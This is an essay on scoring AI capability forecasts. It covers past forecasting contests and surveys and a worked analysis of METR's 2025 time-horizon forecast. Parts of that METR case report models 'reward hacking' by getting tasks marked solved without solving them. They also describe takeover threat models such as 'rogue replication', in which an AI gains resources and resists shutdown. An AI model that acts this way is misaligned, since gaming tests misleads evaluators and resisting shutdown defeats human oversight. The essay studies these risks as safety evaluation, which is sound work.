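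For a range from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, forecasters can use the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the result and the range)

The distance is zero if the result falls inside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so every point outside costs 10.

The company's forecast at the start of this section has an 80% range of 55–95%. Suppose a rival forecaster gives 40–70% and the model scores 82%. The rival's range is 30 points wide and misses by 12, so its score is 30 + 10 × 12 = 150. The company's range is 40 points wide and contains the result, so its score is 40. A useless range of 0–100% would have scored 100, which is better than the rival's 150. If the model had scored 60%, both ranges would have contained the result, and the rival's narrower range would have scored better, with 30 against the company's 40.

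Without a range, nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was off by 20 points had considered such a result likely or nearly impossible. In the 2025 survey, 345 people forecast the best Cybench score, but only 130 gave a valid 80% range.

Forecasters are well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the result about 80% of the time. In the survey, the share of ranges that contained the result varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% across five benchmarks. This suggests good calibration, but it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would be, because everyone was forecasting the same five results. A single company will also need years to build a record. Even a perfectly calibrated company that publishes five independent 80% ranges a year has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least twice in any given year.

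Calibration can also be uninformative. A forecaster can achieve perfect calibration on 80% intervals by giving a range of 0–100% four times and an absurd range the fifth time. The interval score penalises such ranges, so it makes sense to publish it alongside calibration, together with the score a simple extension of the past trend would have received.

### Keeping plans confidential

A company that doesn't want competitors to know how much compute it plans to use can publish a separate forecast for each of several amounts, such as 2 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, without saying which it has chosen. This also prevents it from voiding an embarrassing forecast by slightly changing the training run. But the company would later have to publish the true figure or give it to an auditor, so that someone can tell which forecast to score. The forecasts would still show competitors how quickly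 its models improve with compute.

Alternatively, the company can seal the whole forecast by publishing its hash, with a third party recording the date. If the forecast is short, such as a single whole-number percentage, a competitor can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The company should also number its sealed forecasts and commit to opening every one by a stated date.

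An auditor can see the compute, the dates and the forecast, and later publish only the interval score and whether the range contained the result. The company has to agree in advance to let the auditor publish these, or the auditor may be unable to discuss the forecast at all, as happened with METR and Anthropic. For most companies, the best arrangement is probably to publish forecasts for several amounts of compute and have an auditor confirm which forecast applies. They could reserve sealed forecasts for tests whose expected scores would help an attacker or a competitor.

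## How forecasters' predictions compared with the results

Since 2021, several groups have published predictions about AI that are specific enough to check, and the dates for many of them have now passed. Their forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, although some made a year ahead were very close. They also predicted what higher scores would lead to, such as amateurs becoming more capable in the laboratory, and made large errors in both directions.

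### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created from mathematics competition problems. Another was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

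Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the results. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best score was 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, but the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether models can withstand images altered to fool them.

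The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts were settled. The previous best score was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. One result on one date is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster, but these forecasters had given almost no chance to a score that models reached within a year.

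Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider range would have had a 40% chance of keeping his MMLU forecast from missing, but only about a 10% chance for his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 with no limit on the range. Even for 2026, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50%.

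Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. Forecasters can estimate in an afternoon what existing methods would score in combination, and that estimate is a sensible minimum for any forecast of a best score.

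Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could check those too. A version of GPT-4 set the new MATH record of 69.6%, and he had foreseen most of the sources of improvement. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, which lowered his forecast. He had also forgotten that the next record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respect, which raised it. The GPT-4 version had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, and nobody would have noticed them from the forecast's accuracy alone.

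### The tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress AI made.

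| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' log score was about 2.5 and the superforecasters' was about 3.8 (lower is better). Part of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from not knowing that Minerva had just reached 50.3% at the time of the tournament's first stage. In that stage, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. They raised this forecast considerably in the final stage, but not by enough.

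The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, climate technology and biological weapons. Neither group consistently underestimated technological progress. Both were much too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

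Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which are easy to predict with these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. That is a good reason to compare any panel's accuracy with that of the trend rule.

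### The AI 2025 survey

Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. They recruited mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, so the respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

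One might expect such a group to overestimate progress. On benchmarks it mostly did not.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

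The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast for the end of 2025 below 24%, and o3 had passed that before 2025 began. Forecasts made after the announcement were somewhat too high. The combined median came within a point of the actual score partly because the two groups' errors offset each other.

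The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others did not extend the past trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Respondents were also given an outdated starting score. The organisers listed 35% as the best score, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, they would have forecast about 71%, so the wrong starting score could explain about half of the 20-point miss.

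On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly because companies were training their models for this kind of work. They were right about the cause, but their forecast was 7 points too high. The statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was also too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so the errors probably had more to do with the benchmarks than with the respondents.

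Errors in percentage points can mislead when one score is near the top of its range. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by 7 points and the one for OSWorld by almost 13, but in log-odds the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. The Cybench error was about 1.03 in log-odds, and the error in the 2021 MATH forecast was 1.94, still far larger than any in the survey.

Respondents' accuracy depended little on when they expected machines to surpass human workers. Those who expected this after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but chance could easily explain the gap. AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff, who expect very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, but each of them overestimated progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

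### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in each of four areas by the end of 2025.

| Area and change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Not settled, because OpenAI dropped the category |
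| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The median forecasts for the three settled questions have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The respondents' knowledge of AI gave them no advantage over that baseline on these questions, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

On the biological question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that give meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated this kind of help. The answer was "yes" partly because OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, so forecasters had to predict how cautious the company would be as well as how good its models would become.

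Respondents did worst on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Here too the organisers supplied an outdated baseline. They gave $4.7 billion, based partly on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly five times in a year. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, compared with an average of 81% on the benchmarks.

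But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, made similar errors. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted revenue of only $17 billion. In 2025, at least as measured by revenue, AI forecasters expected too little practical use from a given test score, although they are usually criticized for expecting too much.

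### Forecasts of biological risk

A score forecast is most useful for safety when it comes with a forecast of what the score would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters for both, and published the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

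Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the models available in April 2025 and found that o3 already matched the team. Most of the experts had therefore predicted this ability, which was in their own field, at least five years too late.

Some of this error was about what models could already do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on matching questions. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, more than a year before the o3 result. Forecasters who don't know what current models can do will be wrong about future ones too, and it takes little effort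 to run the test on existing models before asking for forecasts.

The experts' conditional estimates, taken at face value, imply that the risk for 2028 had already risen fivefold, but a second survey later in 2025 found no such rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though this survey defined a large outbreak slightly more broadly, to include one that causes $1 trillion in damage.

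The two panels had different members, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests a risk in conditional forecasts. Someone who expects models to reach a score only after 2030 may assume that they will also have the other abilities expected by then. When models reach the score in 2025 without those abilities, it may mean much less. People who set a threshold years ahead can make the same mistake, so it would help to ask them which other abilities they are assuming.

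The second survey also covered the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, before its results were known. The forecasters expected 12% of the novices who had only the internet to finish the core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial was small, but large enough to refute the 27% forecast. If that had been the true success rate, the chance of seeing only four successes among 77 people would have been less than one in 100,000.

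Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, compared with 16% for superforecasters. Each group of forecasters was small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Virologists may underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner because they find it routine.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It's surprising that most did not lower their estimates, since they had been wrong by a factor of five about the trial. They may have already assumed that other obstacles would stop most attackers. Experts in the institute's earlier survey also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if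 AI companies also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained both numerical predictions and descriptions of events. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

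Among the tests, SWE-bench Verified scores fell furthest behind the forecast. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. AI also sped up the company's own research less than predicted, which the forecasters now think is mainly because they overestimated the speed-up at the outset. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

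The overall figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If every prediction counts equally, the median is 84% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories, which gave it a worse grade. That suggests good faith, but a forecaster should choose the weights before seeing the results. Its figure for coding time horizons also ranged from 66% to 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it used its published graph, which contained an error, or a corrected one.

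Most of the scenario's descriptions held up, including that of AI agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Such descriptions are harder to grade because they would have fitted many different outcomes. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. AI Futures Project now puts it at two months at most.

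### Forecasts for 2026

The 2025 survey's organisers ran another for 2026, which closed on January 25. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so nobody can score them fully yet, but some individual forecasts already look too low.

Cotra predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of December, up from 154 a year earlier. The best score in June was 162.5, almost exactly on course. She also predicted combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

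In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Leaders can see models that outsiders can't, which helps them forecast, but they also have products to sell.

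In August 2025, Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 23% at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average from experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, he predicted 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

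Todd made his FrontierMath forecast before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, so the comparison mixes two versions of the test. A model that solved 94% of the sound problems would have scored only about 54% on the old version. Todd's forecast was therefore about 22 points too low for that version, rather than 62.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours Todd's conclusion. In October, a forecast for December can already be shown to be too low but not too high, because scores and revenue may still rise. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The share of underestimates will probably fall somewhat once all the forecasts for 2026 reach their deadline, though the largest misses are too big to disappear.

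The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a longer record of year-ahead forecasts. It rated 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Readers can't judge this 48% hit rate without knowing the probability of each prediction, because it would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely but poor if they were likely.

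### Why forecasts of scores went wrong

How far ahead the forecasts were made explains little of the pattern in their accuracy. The 2021 MATH forecast was for less than a year ahead and was the worst of those described here. The forecasts in the 2025 survey were for about a year ahead and were mostly accurate. In August 2025, Todd forecast the FrontierMath score for a date 16 months away, and his forecast was lower than the survey's median for a date one year before that.

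Very long forecasts may be even worse, but few have been scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. In two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which suggests that such forecasts are unreliable.

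Accuracy depends on who makes the forecast, but no group has been best throughout. AI experts forecast benchmark results better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, while superforecasters seem to have done better on the laboratory trial. In both cases, the superforecasters expected less from AI. They could be applying the same moderate scepticism to every question, in which case their accuracy would depend on how well AI happened to do. A developer that chooses its panel by past accuracy should therefore check that the record covers the same kind of question.

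Effort and access to information also affect how well forecasters do. Steinhardt thought experts did better in the second year partly because they made formal predictions with some money at stake. In the first year, he had relied on hallway conversations to gauge their views. One forecaster who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament stayed out of the MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did, which would have given them an advantage over outsiders.

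Faulty problems limit the scores models can reach, which can account for some overestimates. The best model at the end of 2025 had solved about 96% of the sound problems in SWE-bench Verified, so respondents who predicted 88% had not overestimated its ability. Because 43% of the original FrontierMath problems were faulty, a score of 40.7% means solving about 71% of the sound ones. Respondents who predicted a score of 40% would therefore have greatly underestimated the model's ability, even though their forecast was nearly exact. One Epoch AI researcher had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, and he blamed himself for it when the result came in, before anyone knew about the faulty problems.

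These adjustments are rough, since models may have memorised some SWE-bench answers and faulty problems may differ in difficulty from sound ones. But they mean that the 2025 survey's forecasts did well partly by chance, because the tests were flawed. A forecast that matched a flawed score gives little reassurance to a company that wants to know when a model will have dangerous abilities.

Forecasters probably underestimated the scores because developers changed how they trained models. Extra training on mathematics raised the MATH score from 7% to 50%, and reasoning models raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. In both cases, people who had noticed the change made much better forecasts soon afterwards. Such jumps are especially likely on new benchmarks, because few people have tried to do well on them yet. One commenter on Steinhardt's first post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language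 benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Forecasters should allow for a jump of that size when scores on a new benchmark are low.

But new methods cannot fully explain the low forecasts, because some forecasters were still too low long after the change. Todd made his LEAP forecasts eight months after OpenAI announced o3. He says he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on the S-shaped curve it is about 0.71 in log-odds, nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

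### Errors about what scores imply

Forecasters who predict a score correctly can still be badly wrong about its consequences. Whether they expect too much or too little from the models seems to depend on how closely the real task resembles the test. They expected far too much in laboratory work, where novices had to handle cells and equipment, which no written test covers. In mathematics they expected far too little, and there the real task is to write a proof, which a model can do in the same form as a test answer.

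In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem this famous by the end of 2027. He underestimated how quickly FrontierMath would saturate. He also underestimated what that would imply, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

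Computer security may be closer to mathematics than to laboratory work in this respect, since a model can carry out an attack through the same kind of interface as a test. If so, a high score on a realistic hacking test probably means more in practice than a high score on a virology exam. The evidence is thin because it comes from one trial with models from mid-2025 and one unusually successful field.

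Some forecasts about consequences cannot be settled, even when they are clearly defined. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would nearly fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. No company will fire its technical staff to test this.

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a repeat of the laboratory trial. Once they knew the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 one. Their earlier forecasts were much too high, but the new ones may be too low because the models of 2026 are far better than those in the trial. The forecasters also said that if a new trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Before the next trial,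 a developer could register that result as one to look for, along with the estimate of what it would mean.

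## A worked case: METR's six-month forecast of November 2025

On November 19, 2025, METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model from OpenAI. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It forecast that the horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below about 13.5 hours until April 2026, and wrote that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. The report gave a score, a forecast and an interpretation fixed in advance, and outsiders can check all three now that April 2026 has passed.

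### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

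A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = σ(s × log₂(h / t))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The constant s is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

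GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes. Together with the 50% figure, this implies that s is about 0.57. On that curve, the model would succeed on 69% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model spends on it, which is usually several times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

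The human times are a weak point. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

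Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate estimated partly from the easier range could be too fast for later models. Overestimating growth is the safer error for a forecast meant to show that models will stay below some level.

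### From a score to a forecast

METR had tried something similar before GPT-5's release in August 2025. It tested whether GPT-5 could carry out any of three main threats, and considered whether further development could make them possible. It limited the second judgement to "incremental" development, meaning improvements no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This was somewhat circular, since it assumed that models would not improve much. In November, METR acknowledged the problem, said forecasts should be based on inputs such as time or compute, and used six months of further development instead.

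METR made the November forecast in three steps. It first used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing data to see how much the results vary. Each sample gave slightly different estimates of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and of the growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.

METR then projected each horizon forward at its growth rate, starting from 60 days before the measurement in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally for that long. METR chose this figure before OpenAI gave it any information on this point, so the company's answer could not have influenced the choice.

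For each future date, METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as an upper bound. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other ways of calculating the bound would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as a more cautious figure. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information that supported this choice.

A simple extrapolation gives much lower figures. Five months of growth from 2.7 hours gives about 4.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months (the long-run rate) and 6.4 hours if it doubles every four months (the more recent rate). Adding the 60 days raises these to 5.4 and 9.1 hours.

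Much of the remaining gap to the 13.4-hour bound comes from uncertainty about the starting point. The 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. From the top of that interval, the horizon would have to grow only 2.3-fold to reach the bound. To do that in seven months, it would have to double about every six months, which is close to the long-run rate.

The starting point also depended on how METR treated cheating and faulty tasks. Models sometimes "reward hack", or get a task marked as solved without solving it. METR confirmed 14 such runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 4% of the model's runs on the two harder task sets, and counted them as failures. METR also found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes the bound rises in proportion to the starting horizon.

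| How METR counted | Measured horizon | Implied bound for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m | 13h 25m |
| Without the seven problem tasks | 3h 28m | about 17 hours |
| With cheating counted as success | about 3h 50m | about 19 hours |
| Both changes | about 5h 15m | about 26 hours |

Only the last combination exceeds 20 hours, and it is hard to defend because it counts tasks the model cheated on as successes. METR also pointed out that looking for faults only in the tasks a model failed always raises its score. Still, the table shows the 20-hour figure left a modest margin.

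The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. When METR asked about several related risks, OpenAI said that the results fitted its own trends in effective training compute, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities. METR could not verify these statements but treated them as true. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR wrote that the company's review had changed none of them.

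### Why METR thought 20 hours was too short

METR was concerned about two abilities that could lead to an AI takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise setting off a rapid increase in AI capabilities. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without human help and resists attempts to shut it down.

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time on tasks of that length. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, roughly five hours. People would therefore have to check the model's work, and METR estimated that reviewing and correcting code in detail takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If so, researchers could become ten times faster only by handing over nearly all of their engineering and doing very little checking. Rogue replication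 would require even greater reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the model.

METR also expected AI agents to do worse on real work than on its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In an early 2025 trial, AI tools sped up experienced programmers little, if at all, although models at the time had time horizons of about an hour.

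These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous in either way. But METR had registered only the interpretation of a low score. It did not name a horizon that *would* be dangerous, or say what it would conclude if a model passed 20 hours.

METR had some direct evidence about longer tasks. It asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version to do two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to look at the stars, and the other was a text-based adventure game. The models failed all five attempts at each. This agrees with the measured horizon, but two projects are far too few to show where the limit lay.

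### How the forecast turned out

Scoring the forecast is complicated because METR changed the tasks two months later. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Although the models had not changed, the new version raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over six months from 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold.

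Wikipedia's *METR* article lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 3 hours 57 minutes on the new tasks. In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov (2026) recorded the results that METR published in February for three newer models.

| Model | Developer | 50% horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 4.0 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 6.5 hours |
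| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 14.5 hours, later corrected to about 12 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex seem to date from before METR corrected its modelling mistake in March, so the corrected figures are probably somewhat lower. A full comparison would also include GPT-5.4, which METR added on April 10.

Comparing these results with the forecast requires converting the bound to the new tasks. The bound becomes about 15 hours if it rises by 11%, as Opus 4.5's horizon did, and nearly 20 hours if it rises by 46%, as the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself did. The OpenAI models measured in February had horizons well below both figures.

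That is only weak support for the method. If METR's uncertainty estimates were right, the bound would hold 39 times out of 40, but a bound set much too high would also hold. METR did not give a median forecast, which would have been easier to test. The bound was also meant to cover OpenAI's unreleased models, and results for public models cannot show how capable the unreleased ones were in April.

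The simple extrapolations are more informative. Applied to the new tasks, they give 6.5 hours for April with a seven-month doubling time and 9.4 hours with a four-month one. OpenAI's models had already reached about 6.5 hours in February, so the slower trend was roughly right or too low, depending on the corrections and on GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to the bound, with a corrected estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A cautious rule would require the upper limit of that interval to stay below 20 hours, and under such a rule METR could not have cleared Opus 4.6 on this test. The result does not count against the forecast, because METR based it only on the growth of OpenAI's models. But the dangers METR described do not depend on which company builds the model, so anyone who wants early warning of them should also forecast the best model from any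 developer.

### When the tasks became too easy

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because few tasks were hard enough to reveal its limits. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that the test had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

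METR had partly anticipated this. In the November report, it considered a hypothetical model that matched the best real model's result on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problem tasks. METR used these figures as a rough minimum for the longest horizon its tasks could measure, though it warned that they were biased upward because choosing the best result on each task favors lucky runs. Both figures were below 20 hours, so the level METR had chosen might be too high for its own test to detect.

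METR (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. On May 8, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, METR could not have used the test to distinguish a model with a 15-hour horizon from one with a 25-hour horizon.

Cheating made measurement harder still as the hard tasks ran out. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on its choices about detection and treatment, presumably of cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, similar choices had moved the horizon by about an hour. Such choices matter more near the top of the scale, where a few runs on a few long tasks determine the estimate.

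### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

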